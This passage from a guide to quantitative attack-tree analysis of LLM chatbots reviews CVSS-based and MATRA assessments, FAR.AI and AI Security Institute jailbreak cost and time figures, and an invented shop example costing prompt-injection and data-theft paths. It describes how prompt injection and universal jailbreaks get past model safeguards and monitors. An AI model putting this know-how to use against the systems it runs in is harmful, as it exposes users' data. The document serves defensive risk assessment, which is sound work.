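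They don't give a matching rule for steps that an attacker has to combine. An unauthorised procedure usually requires both a prompt injection, rated 4, and a weakness in the orchestrator, rated 3 for an insider and 2 for an outsider. They chose 3 as a balance between the two steps. Another analyst could follow the same description but take the lower rating, which would give 2 for an outsider.

The rating of 4 for prompt injection is also doubtful for outsiders. According to the tree, an attacker must first control what reaches the model, for example by hijacking an account or intercepting traffic. An authorised user already has that control, but an outsider who wants to change someone else's diagnosis has to gain it. Nagaraja and Bahsi rate interception at 3 and session hijacking at 3 or 4. They seem to base the 4 for prompt injection only on writing the malicious instruction, although they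 apply it to external attackers as well.

Nagaraja and Bahsi didn't test the attacks on a running system, and they left review by clinicians and security specialists for future work. The scores therefore reflect their own judgement. The order of the four risks is plausible, but the differences between the scores mean little, because each score is the product of two rankings.

### The same assistant with CVSS scores

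In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) reassessed the hospital assistant using scores taken from known software flaws, and this time published attack-defence trees for all three top events. Most paths are a sequential AND, in which a precondition gives the attacker a foothold, such as control of a user's account, and an execution step then uses it, for instance to inject a prompt.

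The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. One part of it, the exploitability score, rates how easy a flaw is to use. An analyst answers four questions about the flaw, and each answer has a fixed weight. In version 3.1 the formula is

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.

| Factor | What it rates | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| AV, attack vector | How close the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
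| AC, attack complexity | Whether the attack depends on special conditions | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| PR, privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| UI, user interaction | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

A higher score means an easier attack. The maximum with these weights is 3.89, for a low-complexity attack over the network that needs no privileges and no action by a user. The privilege weights differ if a flaw in one system affects another, a case that Nagaraja and Bahsi exclude.

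For each leaf, Nagaraja and Bahsi looked for a similar flaw in the CVE list, a public catalog of known software flaws, and used that flaw's CVSS answers. If several flaws matched, they used the one easiest to exploit. If none matched, they adapted the answers from the closest flaw. The answers therefore describe real flaws, but usually in other products, and the two report no attacks on a working assistant.

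They then worked up the tree, giving each OR node the highest score among its children, because the attacker can choose the easiest option. AND and sequential AND nodes got the lowest, because the hardest step limits the attacker. They accounted for the severity of the harm only at the top event. This avoids counting the same harm at several steps and lets a branch such as session hijacking keep the same exploitability score under more than one top event.

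#### The prompt-injection branch

Nagaraja and Bahsi worked through one branch in full, in which an attacker uses prompt injection to interfere with medical procedures. The attack requires one of five preconditions.

| Precondition | Attack complexity | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hijack a user's account | Low | 2.84 |
| Hijack a user's computer | Low | 3.89 |
| Be an authorised user with bad intentions | Low | 2.84 |
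| Steal a key that programs use to reach the service | Low | 2.07 |
| Intercept the web session | High | 2.22 |

The preconditions form an OR node, so together they score 3.89. The execution step is either a direct or an indirect injection, and both score 3.89. The path's score is the lower of the two parts' scores, which is also 3.89.

At the top event, the attacker can change the medical advice, which is a serious loss of integrity. CVSS gives this a weight of 0.56, and multiplying by 6.42 gives an impact score of 3.60. Adding the exploitability score gives about 7.48, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5 out of 10, a "high" rating.

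The precondition score depends entirely on the hijacked computer. In the table, taking over someone's computer scores as easier than typing a malicious prompt as an authorised user, because the user needs an account and the hijacker doesn't. This odd result comes from using CVSS for something it wasn't designed to rate. An exploitability score describes how easy a flaw is to use once it exists. It doesn't include the work of finding another flaw if the hospital's computers don't have that one.

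#### Why most branches score 7.5

Thirteen of the fifteen branches that Nagaraja and Bahsi scored have a final score of 7.5. The exceptions are intercepting the web session, at 5.9, and flooding the model with requests, at 6.5. The flaw they used for flooding had no official version 3.1 rating, so they derived one themselves.

They say this clustering arose because they concentrated on attacks over a network that need no privileges or user interaction, assigned one kind of serious harm to each top event, and assumed that the system had no defences yet. They also say that CVSS can't directly express some problems of language models, such as requests that run up the operator's costs. In their view, the structure of the tree and the change in score after adding a defence are more useful than the score itself, and two branches with equal scores may need different defences.

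The OR rule adds to the clustering because a single easy leaf raises a whole group of alternatives to 3.89, the highest possible exploitability score. The seven branches for cutting off access to records share one group of preconditions, which scores 3.89. Each path takes the lower score, so these preconditions can't affect any of the seven results.

Nagaraja and Bahsi cite earlier work by Bahar and Wazan, who found that CVSS scores vary too little between individual attacks on language models. They expected that combining the attacks into paths through a tree would separate the scores, but it didn't for the system without defences.

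The scale is also coarse. For attacks over a network, the twelve possible combinations of answers give only ten different exploitability scores. At the illustrative shop, the attack that places text where the chatbot will read it works only if the customer opens the chat, which CVSS would count as user interaction. With low complexity and no privileges, the step would score 2.84, the same as a step that needs an ordinary account but no action by the customer. The score would also be the same whether the customer opens the chat tomorrow or in three weeks, a difference that matters a great deal when the top event has a limit of 30 days.

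### Testing the rules for combining scores

Taking the minimum exploitability score across an attack's required steps doesn't account for the number of hard steps. An attack that needs one step scoring 2.22 is rated as hard as one that needs two or ten such steps.

The minimum rule makes sense for skill, where Mauw and Oostdijk also use the value of the hardest step. It doesn't work for time, because two steps of five hours each take ten hours of labour. It also overestimates probability. If two independent steps each succeed half the time, both succeed only a quarter of the time, but the minimum rule would give one half. Nagaraja and Bahsi use exploitability to estimate the likelihood of a path, so their rule tends to overestimate the chance that a long path succeeds.

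A different problem is that Nagaraja and Bahsi replace the complexity of the execution step with that of most of its preconditions, because the difficulty of an injection can depend on how the attacker got in. The execution step gets low complexity if more preconditions have low complexity than high, and high complexity otherwise. In the prompt-injection branch, four of the five preconditions have low complexity, so the execution step does too.

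If an analyst found three more ways to control what reaches the model, all with high complexity and harder than hijacking a computer, four preconditions would have low complexity and four would have high. The tie would give the execution step high complexity, and its score would fall from 3.89 to 2.22. This would lower the path score and reduce the final score from 7.5 to 5.9. The attack would be rated as harder even though the attacker would have three extra options and could still do everything he could before. Conversely, blocking one of the difficult options can raise the score.

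This happens because the rule counts all the preconditions, although an attacker needs only one. It would be better to score each route separately, using the complexity of its own precondition, and take the highest score. The route through the hijacked computer would then score 3.89 with or without the three new options, and adding an option could never lower the branch's score.

Nagaraja and Bahsi choose high complexity in a tie and call this "conservative". A conservative assumption in risk assessment usually overstates the danger, but this one makes the system look safer, because high complexity lowers the exploitability score. Their small example has two preconditions, one with a score of 2.8 and low complexity, and one with a score of 1.6 and high complexity. They describe high complexity as the "tie-free majority", although the count is one to one. They assume a score of 2.1 for the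 execution step, so the path also scores 2.1. If the tie had gone to low complexity, the execution step would have scored about 3.7, and the path 2.8.

The rule also ignores the difficulty of the execution step itself. A provider might have trained its model so well that injections work only under rare conditions. That would justify a high complexity rating however the attacker got in, but the rule would give a low one if most preconditions were easy. The analyst can prevent this by adding the training to the tree as a defence on the execution step.

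The majority count didn't distort the published scores for the undefended system. Every group of preconditions included an option that scored 3.89, which requires low complexity, and low complexity was also the majority rating. The same rule could give misleading results on a tree with more difficult preconditions.

### MATRA and a personal agent

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) uses attack trees to assess OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent in which a language model runs commands, edits files, browses the web and sends messages for its owner. The paper's example is invented but follows OpenClaw's documented features and default settings. A software developer runs an online booking service alone, and the agent answers customers' e-mails for him and can read and change the service's database. This example is closer to the illustrative shop than the hospital assistant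 is, because strangers can write to a system that has access to other customers' records.

The MATRA method starts with the possible harm. Van hamme and colleagues listed seven assets, including the database, the agent's memory and the developer's passwords for other services. For each, they considered what would happen if outsiders could read it, someone changed it, or it became unavailable. This produced nine harmful outcomes, eight of them rated "high" for impact.

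Each outcome can serve as the top event of a tree with four levels:

- The root is the harm, such as customers' personal details leaving the database.
- Below it are the objectives, all of which the attacker has to achieve. Here he must manipulate the model and get the data out.
- Each objective has one or more techniques, such as indirect prompt injection.
- Each technique has one or more vectors, which place it in a particular part of the system, such as a customer's support e-mail.

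The leaves are the vectors, which are specific enough to test. The objectives form a plain AND, so the tree doesn't show that the attacker must manipulate the model before the data can leave. This barely affects timing in this example, since both steps can happen while the agent handles a single e-mail.

#### Scoring the agent's tree

At each leaf of a MATRA tree, the analyst first compares the attacker's skill with the skill the vector requires. The result is high if the attacker has enough skill, and moderate or low otherwise. The analyst then rates how likely the vector is to succeed against the existing controls, on the same scale, and looks up the combined likelihood in a table.

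An objective's likelihood is the highest among its vectors. The whole attack's likelihood is the lowest among its objectives, since all of them must succeed. Another table combines the attack's likelihood with its impact to give a risk score from 1 to 9. Van hamme and colleagues considered a malicious customer with low ability, a competitor with moderate ability, an opportunistic outsider with ability between the two, and accidents. They published detailed results for three cases.

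| Harm | Source | Risk with default settings | Risk with suitable controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' details leave the database | Malicious customer | 9 | 3 |
| Heavy database queries disrupt the booking service | Competitor | 9 | 3 |
| Booking records become corrupted | Accident | 6 | 3 |

In the first case, cutting off network access for the agent's command tool left the risk at 9, because the agent could still send data by e-mail or in its chat replies. The risk fell to 3 only after adding controls on those channels too. The likelihood of manipulating the model stayed high throughout because the agent has to read customers' e-mails.

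In the third case, the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, and the agent mistakenly cancels paid ones too. The tree for this case resembles a fault tree. It can show where the system needs protection, but an analyst can't use it to estimate an attacker's costs or hours because there is no attacker.

#### How much the scores depend on single judgements

In MATRA's table, a vector within the attacker's ability has at least a moderate likelihood, even if a control is very effective. A single rating can therefore change the result for the malicious customer. The customer has low ability, so the risk can fall to 3 only if every way of sending the data out requires more than low skill. If one way required only low skill, its likelihood would stay at moderate, and the risk would be 6.

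Taking the highest value among alternatives and the lowest among required objectives can also make estimates too low or too high. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate the risk when several moderate paths interact, so they recommend looking at all the feasible vectors as well as the easiest path. Taking the lowest value can overestimate the likelihood of a combined attack, as it does with CVSS scores. In the OpenClaw example, the same planted instruction both manipulates the model and gets the data out, so success at one may make success at the other more likely. The overestimate would then be smaller than for independent steps.

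The ratings rely on expert judgement. Van hamme and colleagues deliberately kept the scales coarse and published a rating for each vector so that others can challenge it. They suggest improving the ratings with results from test attacks, but don't report trying the attacks on a running copy of OpenClaw. The customer's attack follows a pattern that another researcher had already demonstrated, which supports its feasibility but not the specific likelihoods assigned to the leaves.

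### Trees with money and hours on the leaves

No known published attack tree for a chatbot gives estimates in both money and hours for its leaves. Several publications include similar-looking numbers that measure other things.

Nagaraja and Bahsi's study with CVSS scores gives costs only for the defender. They rate each control from 1 to 4 by the effort of building and running it, and deliberately don't convert the levels into money. For ThreatForest, Leo and colleagues report the dollars and minutes needed to draft the trees, not to carry out the attacks. *ATAG* (2025) uses attack graphs rather than attack trees to assess applications built on AI agents. Attack graphs map how attacks can spread through a system.

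The closest example for money is *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which estimates how many dollars an attacker would expect to spend on finding a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counts as universal in this study if it works on at least a set fraction of the requests in one area of harm. The estimate depends on three main things:

- the price of each query to the model
- how common working jailbreaks are among the candidates that the attacker tries
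- how much testing it takes to confirm that a jailbreak works reliably.

The study gives one price for an attacker who screens the candidates first and fully tests only the promising ones, and another for an attacker who fully tests every candidate. The price therefore depends on the attacker's method as well as the model's safeguards.

This is a price for one step, so it could fill in at most one leaf of a tree. Even that leaf might not belong in the tree for the illustrative shop, because the thief wants one customer's address and order history and needs only one successful request. He doesn't have to pay to test whether the same input works on many other requests.

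Nagaraja and Bahsi's reasons for choosing CVSS may help explain why attack trees with cost and time estimates are hard to find. Early in a system's design there is little evidence about its weaknesses, and they argue that risk figures would be vague without a large public source such as the CVE list. An analyst can look up a CVSS score in minutes, whereas the cost of an attack depends on who carries it out and has to be estimated from market prices, tests or expert opinion. But an exploitability score can't replace cost or time estimates, because changing the attack complexity from high to low always multiplies the score by 1.75, however much time the change saves the attacker.

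An attack tree with cost and time estimates may still exist in neighbouring fields. Vehicle-security researchers rate attacks by the time, expertise and equipment they require, and some of their work may cover systems with language models. Other possible sources are models written in the Meta Attack Language, a notation for simulating attacks on computer systems, and an attack tree for machine learning that Hoseini and colleagues published in 2024.

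## Putting a cost and a time on each leaf

No published tree gives both dollars and hours for attacks on a chatbot, so the analyst has to estimate an out-of-pocket cost and a number of working hours for each leaf, and note what the figures include. Two people's estimates for the same step can differ by a factor of ten or more if one counts only the successful attempt and the other also counts everything that led up to it.

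### What the figures include

The out-of-pocket cost is what the attacker pays for accounts, queries to a model, computing time, data, and tools. Some of these may be free. An attacker who types into the shop's chat window pays nothing for the queries, because the shop pays the model's provider. He does pay if he uses a second model to write his messages or rents a similar model to practise on.

These costs are easy to underestimate. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) ran an automated attack on ten models, using the same 100 harmful requests for each, and counted more than 97,000 queries, or about 97 per request for each model. The attack could send the target model at most 30 messages per request (six conversations of five turns), so most of the queries probably went to the models that wrote the messages and judged the answers.

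Labour is a separate item, and the total is

total cost = out-of-pocket cost + working hours × hourly rate.

The analyst should record the hours on the leaf and apply the rate later, because a student and a security consultant have different hourly rates. Leaving out labour makes automated attacks look very cheap. For example, *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report by the research non-profit FAR.AI, counts only what the attacker spends on queries, and estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $102. At $50 an hour, two hours spent setting up and watching the search would roughly double that.

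Some costs arise only once, however many people the attacker targets. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakSkill*, describe an attack program that starts with a library of 16 methods and adds new ones as it learns from failures. Several of the added methods also worked on requests and models that the program hadn't met before, without further adaptation. Whoever builds such a library pays for it once and can then use it against many targets. If the preparation costs *F* and each victim then costs *v*, the average cost per victim for *m* victims is

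*F*/*m* + *v*.

In an invented example, preparation costs $2,000 and each victim adds $10, so attacking one victim costs $2,010, but attacking 1,000 costs $12 each. The shop's top event involves a single customer, so the attacker bears the whole preparation cost for that one victim unless he already has the tools. If he does, the analyst should say so in the attacker profile. FAR.AI's prices, for example, are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit of 67 building blocks and pays nothing to develop it.

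Working time also differs from elapsed time. Writing a deceptive e-mail to a customer may take an hour, while the reply takes three days. A program that tries inputs overnight runs for eight hours but requires perhaps ten minutes of labour. The 30-day limit in the shop's top event applies to elapsed time, and the formula for total cost uses working time, so a leaf that involves waiting needs an estimate of each.

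### Where to get the values

A test on the shop's own chatbot is usually the best source, because it covers the actual model, instructions, tools and filters. Testers should begin with the plain request. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. An analyst who assumed that a jailbreak was necessary would have overestimated the cost of those leaves. Testers should record the date, the model version, the number of tries and successes, the minutes per try, and any access that a real attacker wouldn't have.

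Published measurements come next. Specialists may have spent far longer on them than the shop can, but they usually tested a different model and pursued a different goal. For leaves that consist of a purchase, market prices are better than a test. The advertised price must be adjusted for goods that don't work. If a stolen login costs $50 and only one in four works, the attacker should expect to pay $200 for a working one.

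Expert judgement fills the remaining gaps. Experts should give a range and the reasons for it, since a single figure doesn't show how unsure they are. Rating scales come last because a score such as 4 out of 5 has no unit and can't be converted into dollars without further information.

This order is only a starting point, because a specialist's published results from a week of testing a model are better evidence of an attack's cost than an employee's brief, failed attempt on the same model.

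### What testers have measured

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the most precise published figures in hours. They cover universal jailbreaks for biological misuse requests in two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first system, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

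The difference is about fortyfold, but it doesn't establish a general trend, because the report doesn't name the systems and describes much more limited progress elsewhere. The report appeared in December 2025 and covers two years of testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025), so both figures are too old to copy onto a leaf for a model released in 2026.

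OpenAI gives a more recent but less exact figure in its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. It reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing, "often" within hours. The testers could read the exact policy and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and they saw immediately how the filters had classified each message. An outsider has none of this and would probably need more time, so an analyst could use "within hours" only as the lower end of a range. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

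The same system card shows how much the cost depends on the method. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a processor for running AI models. At an assumed $1 per hour, that would cost over $700,000. Yet people with privileged access found jailbreaks in hours. The conditions differed, so the comparison is inexact, but the price of an exhaustive search is clearly a poor estimate of what an attacker has to spend.

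The time also depends on the subject of the request. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, gives about five hours for jailbreaking one model on biological misuse and about 10 minutes for the same model on other harmful requests. The talk attributes the difference to companies' efforts to protect a small set of subjects. A request for another customer's address is unlikely to be in that set, so the shop shouldn't rely on the higher figure.

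A model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it resists attacks, so each leaf's cost and time should be measured on the model itself. Using data from a public competition, the AI Security Institute found that models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to attacks. An upgrade from the same company can also raise resistance in one area and lower it in another. FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in the other areas it found about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more.

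#### Prices for universal jailbreaks

FAR.AI tested four models in July 2026 and estimated what an attacker would spend before finding the first universal jailbreak. The table gives the range across chemical weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

| Model | Screening candidates first | Fully testing every candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102–$206 | $719–$954 |
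| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307–$581 | $1,900–$6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; over $14,200 | none found; over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; over $14,200 | none found; over $14,200 |

In a fifth area, biological weapons, the researchers found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

The attacker in the left-hand column first tries each candidate on eight requests. If it works on at least half of them, he tests it on another 95, for a total of 103. If one candidate in ten passes the screen, he uses an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests per candidate instead of 103. For Grok 4.5 in the chemical area, screening reduces the estimate to a seventh.

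FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives lower figures for Grok 4.5: $58 overall and $24 for cyberattacks. FAR.AI calculated these averages by dividing its spending by the number of jailbreaks it found. The estimated cost of finding the first jailbreak for cyberattacks is $206, more than eight times the average, because it accounts for many of the jailbreaks being variations on the same idea. The higher figure is better for a leaf, since an attacker needs only one jailbreak and can't spread the cost over dozens.

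The announcement also claims that the $58 attack worked in every area. This contradicts the full report, which found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology and counted a jailbreak if it was universal in at least one area. Neither price applies directly to the shop's thief, who doesn't need a universal jailbreak.

### Turning a success rate into a cost

The shop's testers will more often end up with a success rate than with a price. If each try costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the attacker needs 1/*p* tries on average, and the expected cost is

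*c*/*p*.

At $0.50 a try and a 2% chance, this is 50 tries, or $25. The attacker could be lucky or unlucky, though, and has only a 64% chance of success within 50 tries. To succeed with probability *q*, he has to be ready to make

*n* = ln(1 − *q*) / ln(1 − *p*)

tries, rounded up to a whole number.

| Chance of success | Tries | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 | $17.50 |
| 95% | 149 | $74.50 |
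| 99% | 228 | $114.00 |

Most attackers would not use the whole budget. An attacker who budgets $74.50 and stops at the first success spends about $23.80 on average. If each try takes three minutes, the expected working time is 2.5 hours, and all 149 tries take almost 7.5 hours.

The expected cost is a better value for a leaf than the budget that gives a 95% chance of success, because expected costs add up correctly at an AND node and 95% budgets don't. An attacker who needs two independent steps and has a 95% budget for each completes both only about 90% of the time. The analyst can still report the larger 95% budget next to the result, and should do so if the attacker has little money or a deadline.

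Published success rates often cover several attempts, whereas *p* in these formulas is the chance that a single attempt works. Wen and colleagues count a request as a success if any of several attempts works, and Young does the same for whole sets of conversations. His lowest rate was 42%, for a model that could send up to 30 replies per request. If every message had an equal and independent chance of success, 42% after 30 messages would mean 1.8% per message. The attacker would need about 56 messages on average, but an analyst who mistook 42% for the chance per message would expect between two and three.

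A test with no successes still gives a lower bound on cost. If 300 independent tries all fail, a standard statistical rule puts the chance of success per try below about 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. An attacker would then need at least 100 tries on average, which would cost $50 at the price above. The leaf should be marked "at least $50", not "impossible".

FAR.AI used this rule for the $14,200 in its table. The figure is the same for every model and area where the researchers found nothing, so it doesn't show which is hardest to attack. It also applies only to attackers who search the same way. FAR.AI left out methods that adjust an attack to the model's answers, describing these methods as powerful but often more complex and expensive.

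### When tries depend on each other

All of these calculations assume that a failure doesn't change the estimated chance that the next try will succeed. It often should, because the same hidden fact can decide many tries at once.

Suppose there is an even chance that the shop's look-up tool checks who is logged in and so blocks every wording. If it doesn't, each try succeeds 4% of the time. The first try still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance of success within 149 tries is just under 50%, not the 95% it would be if each try had an independent 2% chance. More tries barely help, because an attacker who has failed 149 times is almost certainly facing a tool that checks. The analyst should test the tool separately instead of averaging the two cases.

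Similar inputs also tend to fail together. To account for this, *AI Security Leaderboard* compares the building blocks of the successful jailbreaks and raises the estimated cost if they overlap. If ten equally successful jailbreaks all consist of the same building blocks, they count as one, and the estimate is ten times what it would be if they shared none. The adjustment depends on the assumption that shared building blocks mean shared weaknesses, which is plausible but rough.

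Defenders can make later tries harder. OpenAI may restrict or ban an account after repeated suspicious requests, and it can change its safeguards after it learns of an attack. The best jailbreak from its automated search completed 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test at first and none after additional safeguards. An attacker who spreads his tries over several weeks to avoid a ban gives the provider more time to change its safeguards.

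Attackers can also improve as they go. Wen and colleagues describe a program that chooses methods by their past results and develops new ones from its failures. The new methods increased the average success rate by 17.5 percentage points on one set of harmful requests and by 13.4 on another. Assuming a constant success rate would overestimate the cost for an attacker who learns this quickly.

The cost of an attack with several turns depends heavily on what happens after a failure. OpenAI argues that serious cyberattacks take dozens to hundreds of turns, and that the cost would rise exponentially if each turn required its own jailbreak. The rise is exponential if a failure sends the attacker back to the start. With ten turns and a 50% chance of success at each, he would need to attempt 2,046 turns on average. If he can repeat the failed turn, the average is 20. Testers should therefore record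 whether a refusal ended the conversation or they could continue from the same point.

### When a recorded success is not usable

Researchers often have a language model judge whether an attack succeeded, since people can't read hundreds of thousands of answers. The judge's mistakes affect the estimated cost. FAR.AI compared its automated judge with human labels on 600 answers and found that it wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes.

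A judge that accepts some failures distorts a low success rate more than a high one. If it accepts 2.3% of failures, an attack that never works would still seem to succeed on 2.3% of tries. A measured rate of 2% could then consist entirely of errors, and the $25 calculated above would be meaningless. When successes are rare, a person has to check every answer that the judge accepts.

Missed successes matter more at high success rates. If FAR.AI's error rates applied evenly, a jailbreak that really worked on 75% of requests would score only about 58%, below the threshold for a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. FAR.AI acknowledges that it may have missed some jailbreaks, so the true costs for the weaker models could be lower than those in the table.

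Young's results may have the opposite bias. His main judge and a second judge model agreed on 78.8% of 500 conversations. When they disagreed, the main judge called the answer harmful 74 times and the second judge did so 32 times. If the second judge was right more often, the published success rates are too high and a cost estimate based on them would be too low.

Even a jailbreak correctly judged successful may not help the attacker. FAR.AI checks whether an answer is specific and relevant, but not whether it is accurate. The AI Security Institute warns that a compliant answer may be inaccurate or too hard for a novice to use. But jailbreaks don't necessarily make answers worse. When OpenAI turned off blocking and used its best automated jailbreak, GPT-5.6 solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak.

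If only a share *u* of the successes is usable, the expected cost becomes *c*/(*pu*). With half of them usable, the $25 becomes $50.

The shop's testers avoid most of this uncertainty by using a fake customer whose details they know. A real attacker has nothing to compare the answer with, so he may mistake an invented address for a real one. If he needs to be sure, he may repeat the request to see whether the answer stays the same, which takes extra time.

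### Values for the illustrative shop

The figures below are invented. They apply to a skilled attacker who already knows how to carry out each step, and the later calculations use the same figures.

| Leaf | Out-of-pocket cost | Working hours | Best source for a real shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1. Trick the customer into revealing the login | $200 | 8 | Published measurements |
| A2. Buy a stolen login | $1,500 | 1 | Market prices |
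| A3. Log in and ask the chatbot | $0 | 0.5 | Own test |
| B1. Open an account | $5 | 0.5 | Own test |
| B2. Learn the customer's number | $25 | 1 | Own test |
| B3. Get the chatbot to look up that number | $20 | 4 | Own test |
| C1. Place text where the chatbot will read it | $10 | 1 | Own test |
| C2. Have the chatbot follow the text | $20 | 6 | Own test |
| C3. Receive the data | $30 | 2 | Own test |

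All the figures are expected values that include failed tries. For example, the figures for leaf B3 could come from a test in which one try in 40 succeeded. If the attacker pays $0.50 per try for a model that drafts the messages, and each try takes six minutes, the expected values are $20 and four hours.

The stolen login costs $1,500 here, compared with $50 in the earlier example, because this attacker needs the login of one named customer and may have to pay someone to look for it. In a tree for stealing any customer's data, this leaf would cost much less, since the attacker could buy whichever logins a seller already had.

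The figures also depend on how the shop treats suspicious accounts. In the table, the attacker can make all his tries from one account. If the shop closed an account after ten failed tries, he would need about 4.5 accounts on average for leaf B3. Opening them would cost about $22 and take 2.2 hours, compared with $5 and half an hour in the table. Because a limit on one leaf can change the value of another, the analyst should write such assumptions next to the figures.

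The hours don't include waiting. In branch A, the customer may take days to respond to the trick. In branch C, waiting for the customer to open the chat could take longer than all the attacker's work. The shop could estimate that delay from its records of how often customers use the chatbot.

### When a coarse scale is the better choice

An analyst may not have enough information for figures like these. If the chatbot doesn't exist yet, nobody can test it, so a price of $20 would suggest knowledge that nobody has. If experts' estimates for a leaf range from $10 to $10,000, the middle of the range isn't much use either. A coarse rating can help in these cases, and also when the analyst only needs to decide which threats on a long list to examine first.

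DREAD is a well-known scale of this kind. Microsoft developed it in the early 2000s and later stopped using it because people rated the same threats too differently. The name stands for the five properties that the analyst rates, often from 0 to 10:

- damage, or how much harm the attack does
- reproducibility, or how reliably it works
- exploitability, or how little effort it takes
- affected users, or how many people it harms
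- discoverability, or how easily someone could find the weakness.

The DREAD score is usually the average of the five ratings. It combines how hard an attack is with how much it harms the victims, so it can't replace a leaf value. Suppose one attack scores 10 for damage and affected users, 2 for reproducibility and exploitability, and 1 for discoverability. Another scores 2 for damage and affected users and 7 for each of the rest. Both average 5, although the first is hard to carry out and the second is easy. An analyst who uses DREAD to choose what to test should keep the five ratings as well as the average.

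Discoverability and reproducibility are also hard to rate for a chatbot. Discoverability could go from low to high overnight if someone publishes a working input. A low reproducibility score may be misleading, because an input that works once in 50 tries is unreliable but still cheap at $0.50 a try.

In a cost tree, broad bands with units are usually more useful than point estimates. The analyst can sort leaves into cost bands such as under $10, $10 to $100, and $100 to $1,000, and into time bands of minutes, hours, days and weeks. Bands take little more effort than ratings, and they still allow arithmetic. If an attack needs two steps that each cost between $10 and $100, the total is between $20 and $200, whereas adding two DREAD scores produces a number with no clear meaning. When a test later gives a better value for one leaf, the analyst can replace that band without changing the others.

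## Calculating the cheapest and the fastest attack

Once every leaf has a value, an analyst can calculate the value of the top event with the bottom-up algorithm, the procedure already used for Schneier's safe:

1. Choose one measure, such as total cost, and write its value on every leaf.
2. Find a node whose children all have values.
3. Combine the children's values using the rule for that kind of node, and write the result on the node.
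4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the top event has a value.

At each OR node, the analyst should also note which child gave the result. The analyst can then follow these notes down from the top event to find which attack the final figure belongs to. The analyst handles each node only once, so a tree twice as large takes about twice as much work.

### Rules for combining values

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, give rules for many measures. These are the ones a cost and time estimate is most likely to need:

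| Measure | OR | Plain AND | Sequential AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | minimum | sum | sum |
| Working time | minimum | sum | sum |
| Elapsed time, team working in parallel | minimum | maximum | sum |
| Required skill | minimum | maximum | maximum |
| Success probability, independent steps | maximum | product | product |

Working time is a sum even for a team, because two people who each work for an hour have done two hours of labour. If the team has enough people to start every child of a plain AND at once, the node's elapsed time is that of its slowest child. For a lone attacker who never has to wait, it is the sum of the children's times. If some steps involve waiting, he can work on others in the meantime, so his elapsed time falls between the slowest child's time and the sum.

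### The shop's four attacks

The attacker in the shop example is skilled and values his time at $100 an hour. The analyst first converts each leaf to a total cost. Getting the chatbot to look up the customer's number (B3), for example, costs $20 plus four hours of work, or $420.

In branch B, opening an account costs $55 and learning the customer's number costs $125, so preparing the request costs $180. Adding the $420 gives a branch total of $600. In branch A, tricking the customer costs $1,000 and buying the login costs $1,600. The OR node takes the lower cost, $1,000, and logging in and asking the chatbot adds $50, for a total of $1,050. The three leaves of branch C cost $110, $620 and $230, or $960 together. The top event takes the lowest of the three branch totals, $600.

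The same procedure with hours gives 1.5 hours for branch A, because buying the login takes only one hour. Branch B takes 5.5 hours and branch C takes 9, so the value of the top event is 1.5 hours.

| Attack path | Out-of-pocket cost | Working hours | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, by tricking the customer | $200 | 8.5 | $1,050 |
| A, by buying the login | $1,500 | 1.5 | $1,650 |
| B, with the attacker's own account | $50 | 5.5 | $600 |
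| C, in the customer's own session | $60 | 9 | $960 |

An accomplice could open the account in branch B while the attacker looks for the customer's number. That would shorten the attack from 5.5 hours to 5, but the two would still work 5.5 hours in total, so at the same hourly rate the attack would still cost $600.

Buying the login is the fastest attack only when time is measured in the attacker's working hours. If the seller needed three days to find this customer's login and the attacker could finish branch B in one day, branch B would succeed first.

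### Why the two minimums don't belong together

At the top event, the calculation gives a lowest cost of $600 and a shortest time of 1.5 hours. The $600 attack takes 5.5 hours, and the 1.5-hour attack costs $1,650. No attack in the tree achieves both minimums, so it would be wrong to report them as a single attack. Branch A's minimums also come from different attacks, with the $1,050 cost coming from the trick and the 1.5-hour time from the purchase.

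The mistake is harder to spot when the analyst uses the two minimums in a further calculation. The lowest out-of-pocket cost in the table is $50 and the lowest working time is 1.5 hours. At $100 an hour, they add up to $200, a third of the cheapest attack's actual total cost. The analyst can avoid this by converting hours to money at the leaves, before taking any minimum.

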